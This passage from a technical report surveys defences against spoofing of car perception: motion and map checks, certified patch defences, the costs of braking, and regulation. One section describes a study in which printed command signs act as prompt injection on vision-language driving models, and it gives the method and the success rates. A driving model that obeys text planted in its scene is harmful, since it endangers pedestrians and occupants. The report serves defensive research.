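Results from other teams are less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, built 147 attacked sequences and reported an F1 score of 0.781 for PercepGuard. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked systems that follow a single target, a simpler task than tracking everything on a road. PercepGuard flagged only 2.8% of its adaptive attacks, below the 5% rate at which it mistakenly flags genuine objects. PercepGuard was not intended for this use, but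 the result shows that it gives little protection when an attacker can control the track.

A successor called VOGUES examines an object's parts, such as the pose of a person's body. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report that adaptive attacks need changes 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on tracking did.

Motion checks also work on lidar. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares each detected object's position with the position predicted from its past motion, and reports detecting 98% of false cars. It leaves attackers who inject false points over many consecutive frames to future work. They are the more serious threat, because a fake car that moves smoothly would pass the check.

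None of these checks can find an object that the detector has missed, because there is no track to examine. They would probably also accept a pedestrian projected onto the road, since the image stays in one place like a person standing still.

A change in apparent height can also help reveal a projected image. In the earlier example, a child is projected onto the road with the feet 20 metres from the car and the head stretched out to 60. Software can estimate a person's height from the height of the camera and how far below the horizon the feet and head appear. For this image, it would calculate 1 metre at the start, 1.2 metres after the car has driven ten metres, and 1.33 metres after 15. A real child's height would stay the same, so a fixed rule could reject the projection without any attack data. But a car that tilts by half a degree can change the first estimate by more than ten centimetres,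 and by the time the growth is obvious, the car should already be braking.

### Looking the sign up

A map can expose fakes that look real and move as real objects would. The car estimates its position, looks up which signs should be ahead, and compares them with what the camera reports. A stop sign on a motorway billboard would not be on the map, and nor would a stolen sign put up beside the road. The map can also supply a sign that stickers have hidden. It can't help with pedestrians or other vehicles, which have no fixed place to record.

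The four cars that Wang and colleagues tested don't seem to use a map in this way. They displayed every genuine sign on the parking roof, though no map could have listed those signs. The researchers also checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition, and for 12 they found no mention of a source other than the camera.

If a car rejects every sign missing from its map, nearly all the signs it rejects can be genuine, even when the map is mostly complete. Suppose the map lists 99% of genuine signs, and one in every million signs the car passes is fake. In a million signs, the car would reject about 10,000 genuine ones and one fake.

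The signs missing from the map would often be the ones that matter most. Road crews put up temporary limits where people are working, and a new 30 zone may exist for weeks while the map still lists the limit as 50. A car that relied on the map over its camera would drive too fast past a sign it had read correctly. Conversely, the map may still list a stop sign that the road authority has removed.

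A map is more useful when the rule accounts for the type of road. Stop signs are so rare on motorways that a car could reasonably doubt one even if its map is old. A 30 speed limit sign in a town is much more likely to be real, even if it isn't on the map.

The check also depends on the car knowing where it is. A motorway and the service road beside it may be only 20 metres apart but have different speed limits. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) describes attacks on how automated vehicles combine sensor data to find their position. An attacker who could shift the estimate by 20 metres could make the car look up the wrong road's signs, so that a genuine sign looked fake.

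Carmakers could shorten the update delay by having cars report any road sign missing from the map. They would then need a way to confirm the reports, because every passing car might report the same convincing fake, and enough reports would add it to the map.

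## Model designs that limit what a patch or a sign can do

Certified defences can protect an image classifier against a sticker on a small part of the picture, without any attack data. They come with a proof that holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and can put a patch with any pattern anywhere in the picture, as long as the patch stays within a stated size.

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof holds. If certified accuracy is 62%, no attack within the limits can reduce the model's accuracy on the test pictures below 62%.

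### Keeping a patch from spreading

A neural network turns a picture into features, and each feature depends on a region of the picture called its receptive field. In many modern networks this region is the whole picture, so a small patch can alter every feature. If the receptive fields are small, the patch can alter only the features whose fields it touches. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, give the largest number it can corrupt in each direction:

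$$\left\lceil \frac{p+r-1}{s} \right\rceil$$

Here *p* is the width of the patch, *r* is the width of a receptive field and *s* is the distance between neighbouring fields, all in pixels. The brackets mean rounding up.

A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. If the model's receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most 6 features in each direction, or 36 out of 676. If every feature votes for a label, each corrupted one can move one vote from the correct label to a wrong one. The patch can therefore cut the correct label's lead by at most 72 votes, so it cannot change the label if the lead is larger than that.

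The drawback is that a feature covering 17 pixels can't capture the shape of a whole object. PatchGuard, an early defence of this kind, classified about 55% of clean pictures correctly on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Standard networks classify more than 80% correctly.

### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) keeps an ordinary classifier and covers parts of the picture with masks. It spaces the masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

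If engineers divide a photograph of a stop sign into nine vertical strips, and a patch covers at most two neighbouring strips, four masks are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch. Mask A covers strips 1 to 3, B covers 3 to 5, C covers 5 to 7 and D covers 7 to 9. The engineers first run the classifier on the clean photograph with every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. In this example, it outputs "stop" for all ten combinations.

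An attacker then puts a patch on strips 4 and 5. The software doesn't know where the patch is, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It applies one mask at a time. Under A, C and D the patch is still at least partly visible, and the classifier answers "speed limit". Under B the patch is hidden, and the answer is "stop".
2. If all four answers had agreed, the software would have accepted them. Since they don't, it tests each answer that differs from the majority. It keeps mask B in place and adds A, B, C and D in turn.
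3. The answer is "stop" every time, so the software outputs "stop". If no minority answer had passed this test, it would have output the majority answer.

With mask B in place, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one with the same masks, and engineers have already checked those combinations. This rules out every way of getting a wrong answer:

- The four answers in the first round can't all be wrong, because the answer under B is "stop".
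- A wrong minority answer can't pass the second round. If the attacker makes the answer under A "yield", the software adds B to A, the patch disappears and the answer changes to "stop".
- The software can't fall back on a wrong majority, because "stop" would then be a minority answer and would pass its test.

The proof needs a clean picture and its correct label, and a car on the road has neither. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how well the defence would do on similar pictures, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will classify the sign ahead correctly. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify pictures that already contain a patch.

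### What the proof costs

PatchCleanser normally uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. The table compares it with PatchGuard on ImageNet for a square patch covering 2% of the image.

| | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44 ms |
| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 79 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 672 ms |

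The same classifier without a defence scores 84.8% on clean pictures, so PatchCleanser lowers accuracy on them by less than one point. Its main drawback is the time it takes. At 50 miles per hour, a car travels 15 metres in 672 milliseconds. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames or running the masks in parallel on several graphics cards.

An attacker could also slow the defence down. A clean picture usually needs only the 36 runs of the first round, but a patch that causes many disagreements can raise the total to 666. The paper describes a variant that avoids this but is slightly less accurate on clean pictures.

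PatchCURE reduces computation by splitting the network in two. The first part runs once, and its small receptive fields ensure that a patch corrupts only a limited block of features. The software then masks the features instead of the picture, and repeats only the second part. In a vision transformer, a network that compares pieces of the picture with each other, engineers can shrink the receptive fields by allowing comparisons only within small groups. With nine pieces in groups of three, the network makes 9 comparisons instead of 36, and a patch on one piece can't affect the other groups.

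Splitting the model at a later layer makes PatchCURE faster but less accurate. If the split comes before the first layer, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser. The fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended model, and Xiang and colleagues report clean and certified accuracy 16 to 23 percentage points above earlier defences of similar speed.

### Proving that a detector finds an object

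PatchCleanser gives a picture a single label, but a car first has to find the pedestrians and signs in the frame. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to object detectors. It draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it hides everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then repeats this with the other side hidden.

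If the patch is on a wall to the left of a pedestrian, the software can hide everything to the left of a vertical line between them and keep the whole pedestrian visible. If the patch is on the pedestrian's chest, hiding everything above a horizontal line just below the patch leaves the legs visible, which may be enough for the detector. The software can do this without information about the patch's size or shape, but the proof still requires that information.

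The software starts with the boxes from the full picture and adds any that appear only in the masked versions. To avoid duplicates, it drops a masked version's box if a box from the full picture covers more than a share *τ* of it. An attacker might exploit this by creating a misleading box in the full picture, so the proof calculates how much of the object the final output must still cover:

$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|}$$

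Here |*b*| is the area of the object's true box, |*b*<sub>m</sub>| is the area of the masked version's box, and |*b*<sub>m</sub> \ *b*| is the area of the masked version's box that lies outside the true box. Suppose the masked version's box lies inside a pedestrian's true box and covers 60% of it, and *τ* is 0.8. Then some box with the right label will cover more than 48% of the true box, whatever the attacker does. For emergency braking, this is far better than no box, but a distance estimate based on the box's height could be badly wrong.

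ObjectSeeker certified two to six times as many objects as DetectorGuard, the only earlier certified defence against hiding attacks on detectors, and lost about one point of performance on clean images. DetectorGuard's numbers were low, however. Even with a 1% patch far from the object, it certified only about 30% of objects in one collection of everyday photographs and 10% in another.

With ten lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker runs the detector 41 times per frame, including once on the full picture. It also offers no protection against appearing attacks, because it keeps every box the detector reports on the full picture, even one around a false pedestrian.

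### When a mask hides the digits

Traffic signs were harder to certify than everyday photographs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of each picture. With normally trained classifiers, PatchCleanser certified less than 5% of the pictures.

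The cause was the position of the masks. On the smaller of the two networks, a mask at the edge of the image produced errors in about 3% of cases, compared with 50 to 59% for one over the centre. Covering the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits needed to identify the limit, whereas a dog is still recognisable with its middle covered. The proof fails if any of the 666 combinations gives a wrong answer, and on this network it failed for all 651 speed limit signs.

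Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, placed mostly near the centre. These masked signs count as ordinary data, as do images with random blocks greyed out.

| ResNet-50 classifier | Clean pictures, with defence | Certified | Under a computed patch, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| Training on masked signs | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

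With normal training, the defence slightly lowered the classifier's score under attack, which was 76.6% without it. The improvement in the second row is probably smaller than it looks, because the 4.8% baseline left out training with random blocks covered, which is already part of PatchCleanser's standard recipe.

The patches in the last column targeted the classifier alone, so an adaptive attacker might do better. Accuracy under the worst possible patch must lie between 60.0% and 85.7%. The team trained each classifier only once and added all the patches digitally.

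Smaller masks would hide less of the sign, but the software would need more of them. In these 128-pixel-wide pictures, an 11-by-11 grid would shrink each mask from 38 pixels to 29 and raise the number of combinations from 666 to 7,381. *CertMask* (2025) looks for a more efficient arrangement of masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several labels, still treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single labels.

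A certified accuracy of 60% may be more useful on a road than it sounds. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a car that remembers signs needs to read a real one correctly only once as it approaches. But this doesn't help if the pictures that fail are all of the same sign, and the results for speed limits suggest that they often would be.

### Attacks the proofs don't cover

If a sign fills the picture and is 75 centimetres wide, the patch in the sign study corresponds to a sticker about 12 centimetres across. Engineers can plan for larger patches, but they can then certify fewer pictures. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell from 62% for a patch covering 2% of the picture to 46% at 8% and about 20% at 25%.

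Several stickers are also harder to defend against than one. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63% for a single patch covering 2% of the image and 46% for two patches covering 1% each. Allowing any rectangle instead of a square had a similar effect. Many published attacks on stop signs use more than one sticker, so a proof that covers only a single square gives little assurance against them.

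For a detector that processes the whole frame, the patch also fills more of the input as the car approaches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a poster 50 centimetres wide spans 25 pixels at 20 metres and 100 pixels at 5 metres. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, its share of the area rises from less than 0.1% to more than 1%.

If a billboard shows a complete stop sign, the classifier will label it "stop" under every mask, and PatchCleanser will accept that label in its first round. The proof also doesn't cover a pattern projected across the whole sign, because any mask that hid the pattern would leave too little of the sign to read. PatchCleanser doesn't address false lidar points or radio signals.

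### One network from camera to controls

The defences above assume a separate component that finds or names objects. An end-to-end driving system instead uses one network to turn camera images into a planned path or steering and speed commands. Openpilot works largely this way, and Tesla has described its Full Self-Driving software as end-to-end since version 12. Both cars in Kyle Paul's painted wall tests ran version 12 or later, and only one stopped, so an end-to-end design doesn't by itself determine whether spoofing succeeds.

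A model's design can remove the intermediate results that other defences need. Comparing boxes with outlines requires both, and PercepGuard requires a tracked box for each object. A network that outputs only a path provides neither boxes nor outlines, so these checks cannot be run on its output.

Engineers can train the network to report objects along with its path, as openpilot does. But the network might not base its path on those objects, so they could pass a consistency check while the path is wrong. A separate detector would restore an independent reading but require more computing. Limits on the final command, such as openpilot's caps on acceleration and braking, work with any design because they don't depend on how the network reached its decision.

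Some newer research systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text as output. In DriveLM, for example, the model receives six camera images, three facing forward and three facing back. It answers a series of questions about what is around the car and what might happen next, then outputs an action such as braking or turning. The model's broad general knowledge might help it handle rare situations missing from its driving data, including attacks that nobody has collected examples of. But because the model can read, text that someone has written on a sign can also influence it.

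### Signs that give orders

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a printed sign could take over such a model's decisions. Their attacker can't see inside the model but can send it pictures, read its answers, and knows the written instructions its designers gave it. The attack has two stages:

1. A second language model proposes short commands, such as "Proceed". The researchers put each one on a sign in several images, record whether the driving model obeys, and report the results back so that the next proposal is better.
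2. A search program tries different commands from this list with different colours for the letters and background. It keeps the combinations that work best and tries more like them.

A sign's colours affect whether the attack works, but its wording matters more. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, a sign reading "Proceed" failed in one colour scheme and worked in another. In tests against GPT-4o where the goal was to make the car proceed, a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours worked 58% of the time, while phrases from the first stage in plain colours worked 66%. Optimising both wording and colours raised this to 84%.

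The researchers ran DriveLM's questions on two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B, using images from the nuScenes driving dataset. Across several target actions, the attack worked on GPT-4o in 81.8% of the images used to design the signs. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in new images and in photographs from a small robot vehicle. In those photographs, another vehicle blocked the robot's path and a printed sign told it to go ahead.

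| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New driving images | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Robot, sign beside the path | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |

The signs have a large, consistent effect on GPT-4o. InternVL gave the attacker's answer in a third of the new driving images even without a sign, so its result on those images is much weaker evidence of an effect. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to GPT-4o's better reading of text. If they are right, a more capable model could be easier to attack this way, unless its makers have also trained it to ignore such signs.

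In its explanation for the robot test, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then recommended going forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. For a driving image, it reported the pedestrians and the traffic signals but still chose to turn left into the crossing. In both cases, the sign changed GPT-4o's decision but not its description of the scene, so a consistency check on the reported objects would have found nothing wrong.

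The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English ("Turn izquierda"), so an attacker could choose a language that few people nearby can read.

None of these tests used a production car. The driving tests used still images with the sign added digitally, and the robot results are commands the model gave in response to photographs. The study's simulation of a moving vehicle used a drone, which landed on an unsafe roof in 92% of runs when a sign there read "Safe to land". The researchers also designed the signs using answers from the models they then attacked, so although the signs worked in new scenes, the study did not show that they would work against a carmaker's unknown model.

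### Text as information

A car needs to read speed limits and the handwritten signs that road workers sometimes use to direct traffic, so the simplest defence, blanking out all text before the model receives the image, would not work. Requiring proof of who wrote a sign would also fail, because a public street has no fixed list of people allowed to give instructions.

Burbano and colleagues propose, but did not test, filters for text in the image or commands in the model's output, further training to make the model ignore malicious signs, and certified defences like those used against patches. If the further training used examples of malicious signs, it would also be training on attack data. They argue that the system should in any case judge whether an instruction suits its situation and task.

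One way to limit what a sign can do without attack data would be to have a separate component read the text and pass it on as a fact about the scene, such as "the vehicle ahead carries a sign that says proceed". A fixed rule could then block any path through an occupied space, regardless of the text. This would have stopped the robot from driving into the vehicle in front of it. It would not prevent a sign from sending a car down a clear but wrong road or making it stop on a motorway. The rule also depends on the system correctly reporting which spaces are occupied.

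Certifying the decision with masks would be difficult. If a car should stop for one distant pedestrian, a mask over the pedestrian makes the road look empty, and "proceed" becomes the right answer for the masked picture. So the proof would fail on many of the pictures where stopping matters most, for the same reason it failed on speed limit signs. The first round alone would also require 36 runs of a large model for each decision.

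### Could reasoning expose a fake?

A model with general knowledge about roads might reject fakes that a detector accepts. It could recognize that a stop sign inside a restaurant advertisement doesn't apply to traffic, or that a person printed on a truck isn't walking. GhostBusters' context network checked signs this way, and a vision-language model could do the same for many more kinds of object without anyone collecting pictures of phantoms.

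The CHAI study gives this idea a little support. Some plain signs failed, including one that read "Go Onward", because the model gave more weight to the pedestrians on the crossing than to the text. But changing the colours was enough to reverse that kind of decision. The robot test also showed that a model can describe a danger correctly and still drive toward it.

A direct test would run such a model on the billboard and projection videos that fooled the Tesla and the Mobileye unit, mixed with footage of real temporary signs on trucks and barriers. It would have to count the real signs the model rejects as well as the fakes it catches, since a model that rejects every unusual sign would score well on the fakes alone.

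## Acting on doubtful detections: false alarms, braking and cost

When a defence flags a pedestrian as a possible projection, the car can ignore the pedestrian, brake gently, brake hard or warn the driver. The right choice depends on how often these flags are wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. No spoofing attack on a public road is known to have caused a crash, so the best evidence about needless braking comes from cars that braked when there was neither an obstacle nor an attacker.

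### Cars that brake for nothing

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that slowed suddenly with nothing in their way. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) recorded 354 complaints and no crashes among an estimated 416,000 cars. When the agency closed the case in June 2026, it listed 1,182 reports. The investigation had grown to cover 695,000 cars, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

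Drivers complained of losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed, according to *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026). They did not report any car leaving its lane or stopping completely. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard when it closed the case, but added that the closure did not rule out a defect.

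The complaints began around the time Tesla removed radar from these cars, but they are poor evidence about whether radar helps. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* links the removal to a rise in complaints, while The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* lists it among the changes that coincided with a decline. Complaints also rose after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking in 2021, so publicity probably affected how many people complained.

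The Tesla slowdowns came from Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and cruise control. Two other cases involve automatic emergency braking, which brakes harder.

| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 1,182 | None when the case opened | Closed in June 2026 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | Closer investigation from January 2025 |
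| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | Recall in May 2026 |

The Hyundai figures come from TFLcar's *Hyundai Recalls More than 421,000 Tuscon, Santa Cruz Vehicles for Unintended Braking* (2026). In all four crashes, a vehicle following closely hit the Hyundai from behind. Those four crashes make up about 1% of the reports, and the Honda share is 0.6%. Owners are more likely to report a crash than a harmless jolt, so the risk of a crash from a single false stop is probably lower.

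The camera software in the recalled Hyundai vehicles was too sensitive to objects ahead and braked earlier than drivers expected, according to Auto123's *Hyundai recalls 421,000 Vehicles in U.S. over braking issue*. Hyundai's engineers reproduced the fault on a test track in June 2025, and the new version of the software changes when braking starts. Braking later annoys fewer drivers but leaves less room to stop when the danger is real, and a spoofing defence that delays braking has the same drawback.

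Honda's dealers could not reproduce the unexpected braking, and the company suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025). A driver attacked with a briefly projected image would find the braking just as hard to demonstrate, because the car would behave normally at the dealer's.

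### When to brake for a doubtful pedestrian

Let *p* be the probability that the pedestrian is real, *M* the expected cost of not braking for a real one, and *F* the expected cost of braking for a fake. Braking is the better choice when

$$p\,M > (1-p)\,F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose a car is doing 50 mph with another car behind it, and assume that:

- one in 100 hard stops for nothing causes a rear-end crash, roughly the share in the Hyundai reports;
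- hitting a pedestrian at this speed is 100 times as bad as a rear-end crash;
- if the car doesn't brake for a real pedestrian, the driver or the pedestrian still prevents the collision half the time.

If a rear-end crash counts as 1 unit, *F* is 0.01 and *M* is 50. The threshold is then about 0.02%, so the car should brake if there is even a one in 5,000 chance that the pedestrian is real. The assumptions are rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. If false stops were ten times as dangerous, the threshold would still be only one in 500.

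A flag from a good defence rarely lowers the probability that far. Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrians the camera reports is a projection, which is surely far more than drivers encounter today, and the defence catches 99% of the fakes but wrongly flags 1% of the real people. Out of 100,000 reported pedestrians, it flags 99 fakes and 999 real people, so about 91% of the flagged pedestrians are real. A car that ignored every flagged pedestrian would avoid 99 needless stops but fail to brake for 999 real people. The false positive rate would have to be below about one in five million to justify ignoring a flagged pedestrian under the cost rule.

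This supports braking as a precaution, which Nassi and colleagues suspected was why a Tesla braked for their projected pedestrian. Even a carmaker whose defence detects almost every phantom can therefore have good reason to brake for them. Training the defence on attack data doesn't change this unless it makes false flags extremely rare.

A doubtful speed limit is easier to handle. If tape makes a 35 sign look like 85 and a defence flags the reading, the car can keep its current speed. If the flag is wrong, the driver loses a little time. A defence that is much too unreliable to cancel emergency braking could still be reliable enough to block acceleration.

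### Slowing down while checking

Gentle braking can give the car time to check a doubtful detection. At 50 mph, a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 31 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian 60 metres ahead, it can spend one more second measuring depth or watching how the image changes.

If it holds its speed during that second, it travels 22 metres and would stop with about 6 metres to spare. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared during that second instead, it would stop with about 13 metres to spare. The gentle braking takes less than 5 mph off its speed, so the driver behind has little to react to if the pedestrian turns out to be fake.

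The Tesla case partly supports this approach, since NHTSA judged slowdowns of 10 to 20 mph to be a low hazard. But the slowdowns still alarmed drivers enough to prompt more than a thousand reports, so a car that slowed at every poster it could not classify confidently would soon irritate its owner. An attacker could also exploit this response to slow traffic repeatedly.

If the pedestrian first appears 30 metres ahead, the car has no time to check and should brake hard at once. Warning the driver and relying on them to brake takes even longer. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver covers 56 metres before braking and another 31 while stopping, so the warning has to come at least 87 metres before the pedestrian. Warnings are more useful for doubtful speed limits, or for telling the driver that a sensor has stopped working properly.

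### Why 99.9% is not enough

A check that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If its false positive rate is 0.1%, it produces

$$36{,}000 \times 0.001 = 36$$

false flags an hour. They may not cause 36 separate incidents, because the same poster could trigger a flag in 36 frames in a row. Even so, a defence that is right 99.9% of the time on a test set can be far too unreliable to control the brakes.

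A perfect test result can also hide a high error rate. If a defence's true error rate is *e*, its chance of making no errors in *N* independent trials is (1 − *e*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three:

$$e \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If a test produces no errors in *N* trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*N* at 95% confidence. The check that compares camera exposures caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 test cases, so its true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. GhostBusters raised no false alarms on a few thousand genuine images. For 3,000 images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.1%, the same rate that gave 36 false flags an hour.

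The exact formula works for very small samples, where the approximation doesn't. The Cybertruck stopped for a painted wall in both of its runs, but a car that failed to stop 78% of the time would still have a 5% chance of stopping twice in two runs.

The trials also have to be independent. Consecutive frames of one stop sign are not, so it is better to count hours of driving on varied roads. To show with 95% confidence that a defence causes less than one false stop per 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours without a false stop. That would take 10,000 cars 30 hours each. The defence could run in the background without controlling the brakes, and the engineers would not need any attack data.

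One false stop per 100,000 hours might still be too many. If the 421,078 recalled Hyundais each drove 300 hours a year, they would have about 1,260 false stops a year at that rate. If one in 100 of those stops caused a rear-end crash, there would be about 13 crashes a year. Hyundai issued its recall after four crashes in 18 months.

### What emergency braking and the driver can catch

If spoofing hides a vehicle or makes it seem farther away, emergency braking or the driver may still prevent a crash. Zhou and colleagues tested both safeguards in a 2025 study of adaptive cruise control. Their attacker hacks the car and alters the camera's images rather than spoofing the camera from outside, so the results show how well the safeguards handle a wrong distance estimate, but not how easily someone at the roadside could cause one.

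In the simulator, a car running openpilot at 60 mph approached a slower vehicle from 75 metres away. The researchers ran each attack 1,000 times and counted collisions. The last two columns cover runs in which the driver could intervene.

| Change to the camera image | No safeguards | Emergency braking has its own unaltered camera | Emergency braking shares the altered camera or is off |
|---|---|---|---|
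| Random | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed by a standard method | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed by the study's own method | 100% | 48.7% | 82.6% |

Giving emergency braking its own camera prevented many of the collisions that still happened when it shared one, and this defence needs no attack data. Under the strongest attack, emergency braking with its own camera started in every run, but in almost half of them it started too late because the attack changed the car's speed and distance gradually.

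The simulated driver differs from a real one in ways that could bias these results in either direction. The simulated driver notices any abnormality within a hundredth of a second and responds 2.5 seconds later, which is generous for someone who may be distracted. It can also notice altered pixels on the car's display, whereas a real driver would normally be watching the road. But it considers the gap unsafe only when it is less than roughly a car's length, and an attentive person closing on a slower car at 60 mph would probably brake sooner.

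The team also tried the attack on a 2020 Lexus with openpilot installed. The target was a plastic-pipe copy of a car's rear end, moved by two small robots. The Lexus followed it safely without the attack, but hit it during the attack even though emergency braking had activated. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the collision, too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react.

Simple image filters could not replace these safeguards. Compressing the images or reducing their range of colours stopped some attacks, but at those settings the car also crashed when there was no attack. Combining the camera with radar didn't prevent collisions either, because the software blended the two distance estimates and the camera's error remained in the result.

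The driver can do much less about a false stop. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 50 mph slows to about 5 mph in the 2.5 seconds the driver takes to react.

Emergency braking can also fail without an attack. In NHTSA's preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*). A hiding attack at night could therefore succeed even if it didn't affect the emergency-braking system.

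### What the defences cost

The table compares the main defences on cost. The time for masking was measured on research hardware, and a car's computer might be slower or faster.

| Defence | New hardware | Computing and delay | Can the maker add it to cars already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | No extra time per image, though the model may need to be larger | Yes, if the computer has enough capacity |
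| Comparing boxes with outlines | None | Little, if the car already runs both models | Yes |
| Checking how an object moves | None | Little computing, but it needs several frames | Yes |
| Masking with 36 masks | Probably a faster computer | 672 milliseconds per picture | Unlikely |
| Depth from two cameras | A second, precisely aligned camera | Matching the two pictures continuously | Only if the car has suitable cameras |
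| Checking the camera against radar or lidar | Radar or lidar | Processing the extra sensor and matching objects | Only if the car has the sensor |
| Random timing or coded pulses in lidar | Usually a different lidar | Little computing, but long codes reduce range | Rarely |

Software updates are easier for some carmakers than for others. Tesla can send them over the internet, but owners of the recalled Hyundais had to take their cars to a dealer.

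Lidar used to be too expensive for most driver-assistance systems, and Zhou and colleagues still describe it that way. In late 2024, the Chinese manufacturer Hesai said its next car lidar would sell for less than $200. Installation, wiring and extra computing would add to the cost. Radars and cameras generally cost less, so the sensor's price alone is no longer a strong reason to rule out a second kind of sensor.

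Even $200 is a lot compared with the cost of other safety requirements. NHTSA put the cost of its emergency-braking standard at $354 million a year, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report. That is about $23 per vehicle, assuming 15 to 16 million new vehicles a year.

NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. If a spoofing defence rejected enough real hazards to cancel 1% of that benefit, there would be about four more deaths and 240 more injuries a year. But the benefit of stopping attacks is hard to estimate while there are no known victims.

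### What the rules test

The US standard, FMVSS 127, covers automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

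Most makers have to comply by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The 2029 deadline still applies until the agency completes the change, although some outlets reported the extension as final. Safety advocates called the delay unnecessary, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Carmakers have sued to block the standard, and the head of their trade group says the standard would make cars brake unpredictably without major changes to it.

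FMVSS 127 tests for false activation by having the car drive over a steel plate in the road and pass between two parked cars. Neither test imitates an attack. The standard could also make some defences harder to use, because the pedestrian in its tests is a dummy. A car that ignored any pedestrian without body heat might correctly reject a projected image of a pedestrian but fail the test by hitting the dummy.

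UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, applies to new cars in the European Union and elsewhere. It requires manufacturers to identify threats to their vehicles, reduce the risks and test their protections. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. An approval authority could therefore ask how a car handles projected pedestrians, but the regulation sets no standard test or pass mark for this.

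UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that help with both steering and speed. It requires the system to check that the driver is paying attention, and includes tests on tracks and public roads. The tests examine how the system handles traffic and keeps the driver involved, not how it responds to deliberate deception.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a camera mistakes a picture of a person on a bus for a pedestrian. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. If someone projects the same picture onto the road to make a car brake, the hazard becomes a security matter, even though the camera makes the same mistake. A carmaker with separate safety and security teams could easily end up with neither team handling this problem.

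In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2 systems, and planned to apply it to new models from 2027. The draft focuses on driver monitoring and performance in ordinary traffic, not on spoofing.

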